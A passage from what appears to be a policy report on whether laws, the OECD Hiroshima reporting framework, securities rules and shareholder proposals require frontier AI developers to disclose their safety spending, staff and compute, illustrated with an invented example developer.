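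A company could object that the examples all concern incidents, plans and frameworks. Courts often interpret a general power in light of the examples listed with it, and "may consider" is weaker than "may require". The wording probably still allows DIGIT to ask for something like an annual figure for safety compute. It would not allow the office to set a minimum share, because the power covers only reporting and publication.

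DIGIT does not appear to have proposed any such rule by early December 2026. From 2028 it must publish an annual report, in which it can recommend changes to the Act. If it doubted its authority to require a resource item, it could use the report to ask legislators to add one.

California's officials have much less discretion. The Office of Emergency Services can make rules that accept federal incident reporting in place of the state's own, and the Department of Technology can recommend changes to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Neither can add a required item to the safety framework. SB 53 also overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, probably could not require them to report their safety budgets.

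### What the proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would add

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a much stronger New York bill at the end of October 2026. According to StateScoop, the bill would cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion on developing frontier models over three years, including those that have not yet released a product. Covered companies would report every quarter on how much of their AI research is automated, and state-licensed examiners would evaluate their safety practices. DIGIT could limit the compute a company uses for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risks.

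None of the reporting duties in that account concerns safety resources. But companies would need to know their development spending to determine whether the bill applies to them, and safety spending could be expressed as a share of that total. DIGIT would also need some information about a company's compute before it could sensibly limit the use of that compute. If officials already had a breakdown of compute used for training and automated research, asking how much went to safety would be a small addition.

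### What the earlier bills contained

Earlier, stricter bills in New York and California did not require companies to report safety spending either. SB 1047 passed the California legislature in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as a stricter version of SB 53. SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million in compute to train. The first RAISE bill also had a $100 million threshold, based on a company's total compute costs for training frontier models. Both bills used spending on training to determine which companies or models they covered.

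Both bills would have required developers to put senior staff in charge of compliance, but neither specified how many people or how much money those staff should have. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the first RAISE bill would also have let the attorney general see a company's unredacted safety protocol. Officials could have learned about the company's resources this way only if the protocol described them.

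An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers, from 2030, to hire an independent auditor every year to assess whether they had substantially complied with their safety protocols, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Legislators removed the audit before they passed the bill. The auditor would not have reported how much developers spent, but might have noticed when a company lacked the staff to do what it had promised.

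### Why legislators chose practices

Legislators' stated reasons for wanting disclosure don't deal directly with spending figures. In its findings for SB 53, the California legislature noted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that their reporting was not consistent or sufficient. It called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" and wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. According to a California legislative analysis, Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored the bill, and its purpose is to require frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports.

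In her memorandum on signing the first RAISE bill, Hochul objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. New York dealt with that objection by aligning the law with California's, which meant adopting California's list of disclosures along with its definitions.

Judging by this history, legislators seem mainly to have made an existing voluntary practice mandatory. Companies already had frameworks that a law could standardise, but they had no shared method for counting safety staff or compute. Legislators would have had to create one for a spending rule. The veto of SB 1047 probably also encouraged legislators to choose requirements that developers could accept. Companies might have objected that spending figures were trade secrets, or challenged a requirement to disclose them as compelled speech.

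These inferences help explain why the laws omit spending figures, but they are weaker as a justification. Two companies can cover the same ten topics and still write frameworks that nobody can compare, so frameworks only partly provide the standardised and objective reporting that the California legislature wanted. A well-defined compute figure would be easier to compare. The legislature could have asked a state agency to define that figure first, much as it asked the Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definition of a frontier model.

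### Where federal law stands

Congress has not passed a law that requires frontier developers to report their safety resources, and much of the federal debate has been about whether states may regulate AI at all. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework and created a task force to challenge state laws in court, as Spangler reports. The order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but if Congress overrode the states' frontier laws, DIGIT could lose its power to require a resource figure before using it.

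According to Representative Ted Lieu's office, a federal bill that he and Representative Nathaniel Moran proposed in summer 2026 would require developers to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. A company would have to spend money on that ability, but one that built a working shutdown mechanism cheaply would still comply.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined broader federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026. His main proposals are mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. None of these would require companies to report their safety resources, although evaluators inside a company could see which safety teams were short of staff or compute.

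## The safety research question in the OECD's Hiroshima reporting framework

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that works on economic policy, goes a step further than California and New York. Its questionnaire for AI developers has a section on investment in safety research. But companies answer voluntarily, and the section has no question about how much they invest.

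### The code of conduct behind the questionnaire

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, began the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) in 2023 under Japan's presidency. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. Action 8 of 11 in the code calls on them to prioritise research that reduces societal, safety and security risks, and to prioritise investment in effective ways to mitigate those risks. It does not specify an amount or a minimum share.

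Prioritising safety means favouring it over other work, so outsiders need to know about both to judge whether a company has followed Action 8. For example, the invented developer from the earlier sections uses 4 of its 60 units of research compute for safety. Outsiders would need both numbers to judge whether that amounts to prioritising safety, and they could still disagree.

In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor how organisations apply the code, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* says that G7 officials oversaw the drafting of a questionnaire, with input from companies, universities and civil society groups. The OECD launched the questionnaire in February 2025.

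Participants must answer every question, report at least once a year, and confirm that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check that every question has an answer and that the links work, but do not assess the substance. The OECD may remove a company from its public list if the company gave inaccurate information or acted inconsistently with its report.

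### What section 6 asks

Section 6 of the original questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, covers research and investment. It has four questions:

- **6a** asks how the organisation advances research and investment related to security, safety, bias and disinformation, fairness, explainability and interpretability, transparency, robustness or trustworthiness.
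- **6b** asks how it collaborates on and invests in research on content authentication and provenance, meaning ways to show where a text, image or video came from.
- **6c** asks whether it takes part in projects, collaborations and research investments that support AI safety, security and trustworthiness, or tools for evaluating and mitigating risk.
- **6d** asks what research or investment it is pursuing to minimise socio-economic or environmental risks from AI.

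Because 6a is a "how" question, a company can answer it completely by describing its teams and programmes. In the terms used earlier, 6a is practice disclosure, even though its subject is investment. If a company did volunteer a total for everything 6a lists, the figure would cover much more than safety investment, since work on fairness or disinformation may have little to do with managing severe risks.

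### What four developers answered

Anthropic gave the least detail. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers each of the four questions by directing readers to sections of the Transparency Hub on the company's website. A table in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic's whole report at 10 pages and Microsoft's at 60. MGOIT, a Romanian organisation with fewer than ten employees, filed 22 pages, so the length of a report is evidently a poor guide to the amount of safety work behind it.

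OpenAI wrote "We invest heavily in internal research" in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) but gave no amount. It described teams that probe models for failures, research on interpretability and bias, and grants to outside researchers. For questions 6b and 6c, it referred readers to an earlier answer on content provenance. That answer mentions a $2 million fund that OpenAI set up with Microsoft, but the fund pays for AI education.

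In its answer to question 6a of the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Google gave only one figure, more than 300 published papers on responsible AI. It also mentioned the AI Safety Fund, which it and other developers founded to give grants to researchers, but did not say there how much it had contributed. In the next section, on benefits to society, Google reported $120 million for AI education and training.

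Microsoft supplied the most figures. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* lists $20 million in cloud computing credits for a US government pilot that gives academics access to AI resources. It also lists 38 research grants and 13 collaborations involving 24 outside fellows. But the grants cover drug discovery and agriculture as well as AI safety, and Microsoft did not say how much went to each. The same answer describes PromptWizard, a tool that improves the instructions people give to language models. This work is closer to capabilities research than to safety research because it makes models perform better on ordinary tasks.

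| Developer | Main figures in or cited by section 6 | Unit | Comparable with another developer's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | None | No |
| OpenAI | $2 million education fund, by reference to section 5 | Dollars, jointly with Microsoft | No, because it is not for safety research |
| Google | More than 300 papers | Papers | No, because it covers no stated period and a broad subject |
| Microsoft | $20 million in credits, 38 grants, 13 collaborations, 24 fellows, over 300 papers | Dollars of credit, grants, projects, people, papers | No, because much of the work is not about safety |

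Google and Microsoft both report about 300 papers, but these numbers don't show which company does more safety research, because the companies counted different things. Google counted its own publications on responsible AI, while Microsoft counted papers from a programme that gives academics access to AI models. One of that programme's three goals is to speed up discovery in the natural sciences.

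None of the four gave a total for safety spending, staff or compute, so readers cannot calculate a safety share for any of them from these answers. The dollar amounts are for money or credits that went to outsiders. Companies usually announce such gifts anyway, but not the cost of their own safety teams, which is probably far larger.

### What the OECD concluded from the answers

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published in September 2025, analyses reports from 20 organisations. One of its ten main findings, as summarised in the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, is that "investment in AI safety is growing". According to the summary, organisations are devoting resources to areas such as cybersecurity, bias detection and fairness evaluation through their own research, open-source work and partnerships, but it gives no figure for this investment.

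The reports are weak evidence for this finding, though it may well be true, since the companies were growing quickly. This was the first round, so the OECD had no earlier reports for comparison, and the four developers above did not state their total investment for any year. Safety investment could also have grown while its share of research fell, if the companies expanded their other research faster.

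The OECD acknowledged that the reports were sometimes hard to compare. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, attributes the wide variation among them partly to the unstructured questionnaire. Participants asked for drop-down menus and other structured responses, according to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*. They also strongly opposed any ranking of the reports, arguing that it could penalise honesty and discourage companies from taking part.

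### What Version 2.0 changed

The OECD launched a revised questionnaire on 28 May 2026. Tick-boxes replaced much of the free text, and organisations receive different questions depending on whether they develop models, build applications or use other people's systems. The OECD (2026) promised "comparable information on their AI practices" in its press release.

In the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, question 28 replaces 6a. It asks whether the organisation advances research and investment in any of eight areas:

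- security
- safety
- data quality and representativeness
- information integrity
- system performance and outcomes
- explainability or interpretability
- transparency
- robustness or reliability

The form marks the tick-boxes as required, but not the follow-up, 28.A, which asks for a description of the main initiatives, such as dedicated safety teams or funding for research programmes. The question on provenance research has moved to the section on labelling AI-generated content, and socio-economic and environmental research has its own question.

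The new format makes answers easier to count, but a ticked box gives less information than a written paragraph. Every frontier developer can truthfully tick "safety", whether it has four safety researchers or 400. The form also adds an area called "system performance", with accuracy and consistency as examples. A company could tick it for work that only makes its models more capable.

Version 2.0 does ask about amounts in one place, an optional item at the end of the section on transparency reporting that asks organisations to estimate the staff time and annual expenses of their "compliance activities". The form does not define this term, and compliance is at best a small part of safety investment. Still, the item shows that the OECD is willing to ask companies about their staff time and spending, and a similar item under question 28 would be a modest addition.

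More than 50 organisations pledged to use the new form, and the OECD (2026) encouraged them to file by 1 September so that its next analysis could include their reports. The OECD's list shows about 30 reports published on 2 October, including ones from Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI, and four more in November. Amazon and Mistral AI had pledged to file, but neither had a report among them. The OECD does not request a figure in question 28, so any company that included one in its new report did so by choice and used its own definition of safety. In its next analysis, the OECD can count how many organisations ticked each area, but it will have no common basis for adding up what they invested.

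### What an open question can and cannot reveal

Open answers show what kind of work a company does, which a headcount would not. OpenAI's answer, for example, names specific problems such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model will read. It also links to published research that outsiders can check. Several participants told the OECD that preparing a report had clarified roles and improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams.

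But the answers are a poor way to detect change. Suppose the invented developer halves its safety compute from 4 units to 2 and keeps all its teams and programmes. Its answer to 6a and its ticks under question 28 could stay exactly the same. A reader would notice a cut only if the company closed a programme it had previously named.

Vague answers also carry little legal risk. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could apply to a public report to the OECD. "We invest heavily" would be very hard to prove false, while a claim that 400 people work on preventing catastrophic misuse could be checked against payroll records. A company's lawyers therefore have some reason to prefer a vague answer unless the questionnaire requires a number.

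### A version of 6a that would produce comparable answers

A better question would cover amounts and the totals needed to interpret them, for example, "In your last financial year, how much money, staff time and compute did your organisation devote to research whose main purpose was to make AI models safer, and how much to all AI research and development?"

The question would need instructions so that companies answer it the same way. Companies would report misuse classifiers, security, compliance and grants to outsiders on separate lines. Projects that serve both safety and capabilities would also have their own line, so that readers could see how much the result depends on them. Staff time would be reported as full-time equivalents and compute in GPU-hours, with a common method for converting between chips and standard categories for the compute. Each company would also report the previous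 year's figures under the same definitions. It could write "not measured" or "withheld", but could not leave a box empty or give a link instead of an answer.

Answers to that question would clearly show the invented developer's cut in safety compute from 4 units to 2. If the company moved that compute to capabilities research, safety's share of research compute would fall from 6.7 to 3.3 percent and its share of spending from 7.5 to 5 percent. The staff share would stay at 10 percent, which is a good reason to ask for all three figures. Readers would still need something like the existing description to judge the quality of the research.

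The OECD could also start by asking for ranges. Version 2.0 already lets organisations report their number of employees as a range, and question 28 could offer safety shares of under 1 percent, 1 to 5 percent, 5 to 10 percent and so on. Ranges would hide small changes, but they would reveal less to competitors and would not require precise accounts.

### What governments and companies would have to agree on

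Defining safety research would be the hardest part. The definition would fit naturally in the shared glossary that participants have already asked the OECD for. Companies have influence over the wording because they contributed to the original questionnaire, and Microsoft says it contributed to the informal task force behind Version 2.0, as IT Brief UK reports. Their help would be valuable because they know how their internal records work, but they would also have an interest in a definition broad enough to make their figures look good. Governments would therefore need to include independent researchers in the discussion.

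Companies would also have more work to do. The original questionnaire takes about three to four hours, according to the OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework*. Sorting a year of compute by purpose would take much longer, at least the first time. The OECD could limit the burden by asking only large model developers to answer the question, because some organizations that file reports under the framework, such as Fayston Preparatory School in Korea, have no need to count GPU-hours.

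Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle. The OECD publishes every report in full and tells organisations not to include confidential or proprietary information, so a company that regards its division of compute as a trade secret would be following the rules by leaving it out. For the figures to be published, companies would have to agree that the totals, or at least the shares, are not secret. Otherwise the OECD would have to collect them privately. Its rules may allow this, since they let it request non-public supporting information.

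Participants' objection to ranking would be difficult to satisfy, because even if the OECD declined to publish a league table, journalists would quickly make one from the reported percentages. A company that expected to rank last could stop filing, and the only penalty under the framework would be removal from the list.

The G7 governments work by consensus, and the United States has called for minimal burdens on AI companies at home, so they may not agree soon to a question about amounts. Without waiting for them, the EU's AI Office could take a definition from the OECD's discussions and use it in its own requests for information, which companies have to answer.

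## Securities law and the gap for privately held developers

Answering the OECD is voluntary, but companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must publish audited accounts and describe their main risks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces these duties, and investors can sue over misleading statements. The rules are meant to help people decide whether to buy, sell or vote shares. A frontier developer therefore must disclose its safety investment only if the amount matters to those decisions and a rule calls for it, or if leaving it out would make another statement misleading. Developers that have never sold shares to the public must publish very little.

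### What makes a fact material

Most disclosure duties in US securities law cover only material facts. The Supreme Court defined the term in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a dispute over what a company should have told shareholders before they voted on a takeover. An omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. In other words, disclosing it must be likely to significantly alter the "total mix" of information that investors have. The Court rejected a lower standard, which would have covered anything a shareholder *might* consider important, because companies afraid of lawsuits would then bury shareholders in trivial information.

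In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court applied the same materiality test to buying and selling shares. Basic, a manufacturer, had publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger when it was. Merger talks often fail, so the Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude. An unlikely event can therefore be material if it would be large enough, and many people think of AI accidents as unlikely but potentially large events.

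### When a company can stay silent

Companies do not have to disclose every material fact. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), investors sued a company whose subsidiary stored heavy fuel oil because it had not discussed a coming international limit on sulphur in shipping fuel. Its share price had fallen about 41 percent when it reported a drop in storage contracts. The investors relied on Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main anti-fraud rule. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the part of the rule covering misleading statements prohibits half-truths but not "pure omissions", even when another regulation required the company to disclose the omitted fact. If a child eats a whole cake, the Court explained, telling his parents nothing is a pure omission, while telling them only that he had dessert is a half-truth.

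A developer whose annual report never mentions safety spending has therefore made at most a pure omission. If it announced that it had hired 50 more safety researchers but didn't disclose that it had halved their compute, investors could argue that it had told a half-truth.

A warning about a risk can also mislead if the risk has already occurred. A federal appeals court held in 2021 that investors could sue Alphabet for warning that security problems might occur when it already knew of one in its social network, Google+. A developer would face a similar argument if it warned that it "may be unable" to give safety research enough compute after it had cut that compute.

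Omitting information is riskier in a registration statement, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes a company liable for leaving out a material fact that the rules require it to disclose. The SEC can also act against companies that omit required items from later reports.

None of the standard items mentions safety research, but a few could require companies to disclose related facts. Companies must discuss significant risks, known trends that are reasonably likely to affect their results materially, and the material effects of complying with government regulations. They must also report how many people they employ and, where material, any workforce measures they focus on in managing the business. A developer whose executives set targets for safety headcount might have to publish those numbers.

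### What the accounts show

US accounting rules require companies to report their total research and development expense. That total combines spending on safety research, such as a study of how models deceive people, with spending on training runs for more capable models. It also leaves out some safety investment. Companies would probably record the cost of running misuse classifiers on customers' requests as a cost of serving customers, and compliance lawyers' pay as an administrative expense.

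Among securities rules, the one on business segments is the most likely to make companies disclose their safety spending. Since 2024, listed companies have had to disclose significant expenses that are regularly reported to their "chief operating decision maker", usually the chief executive, if those expenses are included in a segment's reported profit. The rule also applies to companies with only one segment. Suppose the hypothetical developer's chief executive receives a quarterly statement of safety expenses, which total $0.9 billion a year. The company would have to publish that figure if it counted as significant.

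The company could avoid this by giving its chief executive only the research total, or by reporting safety work in GPU-hours and headcount. Reporting safety spending as a percentage might not avoid the rule, because the rule also covers expenses that someone could easily calculate from the information provided. The rule therefore gives a company that wants to keep its safety budget private a reason to leave it out of its main management accounts.

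The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting rules, has issued a new standard, ASU 2024-03, that will require companies to break down their main expense lines by type. The types include employee pay, depreciation, amortisation of intangible assets and purchases of inventory. Companies must describe the remaining expenses in words. The standard applies to financial years beginning after 15 December 2026, so most companies will first use it in annual reports published in early 2028.

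| Rule | What the invented developer reports | Where its $0.9 billion of safety research appears |
|---|---|---|
| Total research and development | $12 billion | Inside the total |
| Segment expenses | Significant expenses that its chief executive regularly receives | Separately, but only if it is one of those expenses |
| ASU 2024-03 | $3 billion for pay and $9 billion for other costs, if it rents its compute | $0.3 billion inside pay and $0.6 billion inside other costs |

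If the company owned its chips, much of the $9 billion would appear as depreciation. Either way, the new standard classifies costs by what the company bought, not by whether it was used for safety work. The company could move half its safety compute to capabilities research without changing its research total or the breakdown by type, and an auditor would have no reason to object because the accounts would still be correct.

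### What private companies have to file

A US company can raise billions of dollars without a public offering. Most large private companies sell shares to institutions and wealthy individuals under an exemption from registration, then file a short notice, Form D, within 15 days of the first sale. The form lists the company's executives and directors and the amount it is raising. It does not include financial statements, and the company can decline to give even a range for its revenue.

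Regular public reporting usually begins when a company lists its shares or makes a registered offering. It can also begin once a company has more than $10 million in assets and a class of shares with 2,000 holders of record, or 500 who do not meet the SEC's tests of wealth or expertise. Employees who received their shares as pay generally don't count, so a developer can have thousands of employee shareholders and remain private. If the developer gives employees more than $10 million in shares in a year, it must give them financial statements and risk information, but it does not have to publish either.

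Large investors can negotiate for more. An investor could ask for the safety budget before buying shares, though the answer would normally stay confidential.

Some information about private developers also appears in the filings of companies that deal with them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (2026) counted 999 SEC filings that named Anthropic between 1 January and 17 July 2026, before Anthropic went public. An investor's filing might give the value of its stake, and a supplier's filing might give the size of a compute contract, but neither company would usually know how much of that compute went to safety.

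A company preparing to go public can first send the SEC a confidential draft of its registration statement. According to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, the company must make its drafts public at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. The public may therefore first see a company's accounts only weeks before its shares start trading.

### What public benefit corporations owe their stockholders

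Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must consider more than profit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

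Delaware, where both are incorporated, requires such companies to report to their stockholders at least every two years on how they have promoted the public benefit. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards it adopted to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. A board that chose safety's share of research compute as a standard would have to report on it. But the board selects the standards, so it could choose the number of published safety papers instead. The law does not require an audit or publication, though a company's charter or bylaws can.

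Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. In a listed company, they must own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, $2 million is about 24,100 shares. Stockholders who meet the threshold would still struggle to win a suit over a cut in safety research, because directors meet the duty if they make an informed and disinterested decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve.

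Ordinary stockholders could not change much by voting either. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects a majority of Anthropic's directors, and a company owned by the founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Stockholders who disliked a cut in safety research would probably have to sell their shares or persuade the trust to act.

### Which developers publish accounts

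By December 2026 several frontier developers were part of listed companies, but their accounts cover very different businesses.

| Developer | Position in December 2026 | What the public accounts cover |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed in November 2026 | Anthropic itself |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, which listed in June 2026 | Rockets, satellites and an AI unit that includes the social network X |
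| OpenAI | Private | No published accounts of its own |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet | Search, advertising, cloud computing and other businesses |
| Microsoft and Meta | Listed for many years | Software, cloud computing, games, social networks and devices |
| Zhipu and MiniMax | Listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 | Mainly their AI businesses |

Anthropic filed its S-1 registration statement on 26 October. It set the share price on 18 November, and investors had bought 1.127 billion shares by the time the offering closed two days later (Anthropic, 2026). The shares were worth about $93.5 billion at the offering price. Anthropic's first annual report should follow in early 2027.

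OpenAI confidentially filed IPO paperwork with the SEC in June (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). In late October, *Anthropic's S-1* (Parekh, 2026) reported that observers expected OpenAI to list in 2027. Until OpenAI publishes a registration statement, outsiders will not have even its audited total for research spending.

At the largest companies, even an expensive safety team could be invisible in the accounts. Alphabet reported about $49 billion of research and development expense for 2024, so a safety budget of $0.9 billion, the invented developer's figure, would have been less than 2 percent of the total. Alphabet reports some shared AI research, including the development of its general models, separately from the results of its individual businesses. This gives investors a slightly better view of its AI costs but does not show how they divide between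 safety and capabilities.

Zhipu and MiniMax must also report their total research expense under international accounting standards. A company with substantial revenue that lists under the Hong Kong exchange's rules for specialist technology firms must generally devote at least 15 percent of its operating spending to research and development. An exchange can therefore make a share of spending a condition of listing, although a company could meet this requirement without doing any safety research.

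### What Anthropic and SpaceX told investors

*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's account of its risks takes up about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in its filing. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the account at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks, and that the insurance industry as a whole might not be able to cover the damage from a catastrophic accident.

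Anthropic described the drawbacks of safety mainly as lost freedom and slower growth. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes passages in which the company warned that the regulation it supports could increase its compliance burdens, limit its products and affect when it releases new models. The company also warned that regulators have used its disclosures to justify scrutinizing it more closely than they do "less transparent competitors". A company with that experience has a commercial reason not to publish a safety budget unless its rivals do the same.

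Anthropic's filing shows that it spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, about 55 percent of its $16.286 billion revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Investors cannot calculate Anthropic's safety spending by multiplying the $8.945 billion by the 6 percent safety share it published in September, because that figure was a share of research compute in a single week.

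*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, lists ten main lessons. They cover Anthropic's cash, growth, governance and compute commitments, but do not include a safety budget, headcount or compute share. This suggests the filing has no prominent figure for safety investment, though it could contain a less noticeable one. Mowshowitz thinks that, to sound like a normal business, the company downplayed both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

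Anthropic also told investors that its models increasingly perform its research, including safety research. If models take over work from people, safety headcount could fall while the amount of safety research rises. A safety figure in an annual report would then need to include compute as well as staff.

SpaceX's filing presents AI safety largely as a source of legal risk. The company named the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the regulatory risks for xAI, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). It also warned that it could lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexually abusive imagery from xAI, as The Jerusalem Post reported. Investors can learn from these warnings how poor safeguards might hurt the company, but not how much it spends on safeguards.

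SpaceX's AI unit, which contains xAI and X, had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). Even a figure for the unit's total safety spending would be hard to interpret, because it could include the cost of moderating posts on X.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and calls for a second prospectus to cover them. The objection applies to securities law generally, because a harm that falls entirely on outsiders, and never leads to a lawsuit, a fine or a lost customer, may not matter to a reasonable investor.

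### Would halving the safety share be material?

Suppose the invented developer has gone public and advertises itself as the most careful company in the industry. Between its first and second annual reports, it moves 2 of its 4 units of safety compute to capabilities research. This cuts safety's share of research compute from 6.7 to 3.3 percent, but the company publishes neither figure.

A stockholder could argue that the company's reputation for safety is one of its main assets. Customers may choose it because they trust its models, and researchers may accept lower pay to work there. News that it had halved its safety compute could therefore hurt sales and recruitment. Anthropic warned investors that any safety controversy "could prove significantly damaging to our business". If the company were a public benefit corporation with a safety purpose, stockholders might also want to know whether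 its directors were taking that purpose seriously.

The test in *Basic* provides another argument. If the cut raised the annual chance of a $40 billion accident from 1 to 1.5 percent, the expected loss would rise by $200 million a year, and the company might be unable to insure against it. But nobody can reliably estimate how much a unit of safety compute changes the chance of an accident, so a court would have to weigh a speculative harm even though the cut itself was certain.

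The company would point out that it had moved only $300 million, which is 2.5 percent of its research spending and, if its annual revenue were $20 billion, 1.5 percent of revenue. Small amounts can still be material, and SEC staff have warned since 1999 that companies should not treat an accounting error as immaterial just because it is below 5 percent. The company could also say that its researchers had found cheaper ways to run the same tests, or that safety compute is a poor measure of how safe its models are.

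Investors seeking financial returns might welcome a company's decision to shift spending from safety to capabilities research. The research could produce a better model and higher profits, while the public would bear much of the harm from an accident. Investors' approval would support the case that the cut in safety spending was material, since the test is whether they would consider a fact important, whichever way it affected their decision. But their approval would not make the company's directors any more cautious.

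A court would probably not decide that the cut was material based on the compute figures alone. Even if it did, the company could usually stay silent under *Macquarie*, unless the cut contributed to something it had to report, such as a known trend likely to affect its results. The stockholder's case would depend on what the company had said.

A statement that "safety is at the heart of everything we do" would probably be too vague to support a legal claim. A false figure would be much easier to challenge. If a company's research compute rose from 60 to 150 units between two reports and its safety compute rose from 4 to 5, safety's share would halve from 6.7 to 3.3 percent, and repeating the old figure in the second report would be false. The hardest case would be if this fast-growing company instead announced, truthfully, that it had used more compute for safety than ever before. Investors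 could argue that this was a half-truth, particularly if the company had presented the increase as evidence of its priorities.

If the company published 6.7 percent in its first report, it would not clearly have to publish 3.3 percent in its second. The first figure accurately described a past year, and courts are reluctant to make companies update historical facts. Investors would notice that the figure was missing, but they would not know whether the share had fallen slightly or by half.

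### Enforcement over exaggerated claims

US authorities have already punished companies for exaggerating their use of AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges over such claims. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company formerly listed on Nasdaq, had misled investors about an AI system for taking drive-through orders, most of which needed human help.

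Private companies are also subject to the anti-fraud rules. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of Nate, a privately held shopping app company that had raised more than $42 million. They alleged that Saniger told investors AI completed customers' purchases when contractors were completing them by hand. OpenAI would face the same kind of liability if it gave investors a false safety figure in a private share sale.

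These cases concerned what AI products could do. A case against the coal company Massey Energy is closer to a dispute over safety investment. Massey had told investors that safety was a priority and cited its low accident rates. After an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010, investors alleged that those statements were misleading, and in 2012 a federal court in West Virginia allowed their claims to proceed. The case settled for $265 million.

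Massey's investors could support their claims with years of government inspection records. Investors in an AI developer would have far less evidence, and US law generally requires them to set out detailed facts about the alleged fraud before they can demand the company's internal records. They would therefore usually need a whistleblower or a regulator to discover the cut in safety spending first.

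## Requests from shareholders and rating organisations

Shareholders can ask a company for its safety figures by putting the request to a vote at the annual meeting. Rating organisations can also ask, and they publish a grade whether or not the company replies. Neither can force a company to answer. Shareholders have voted on many AI proposals at the largest technology companies, but the main ones asked about risks and oversight rather than safety figures. One rating organisation has asked developers how many people work on safety.

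### How a shareholder proposal works

Under the SEC's Rule 14a-8, a listed company must generally include a shareholder's proposal in its proxy materials, the documents it sends shareholders before a vote. Morgan Lewis' *SEC Division of Corporation Finance Announces Major Changes to Rule 14a-8* (2025) explains that the company can exclude a proposal only on procedural or substantive grounds listed in the rule. The shareholder must have owned at least $25,000 of the company's shares for one year, $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three, and has 500 words to make the case. Most proposals are requests, so a board can ignore even one that wins a majority, although investors might then vote against the directors.

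A company can exclude a proposal on procedural grounds, such as when the shareholder missed the deadline or owns too few shares. On substantive grounds, it can argue that state law does not allow the proposal, that it has already implemented the proposal, or that the proposal concerns its "ordinary business". It can also exclude a repeat of a recent proposal that won little support. For example, if shareholders have voted on the same subject twice in five years, the company can exclude a third proposal for three years unless the second won at least 15 percent of the vote.

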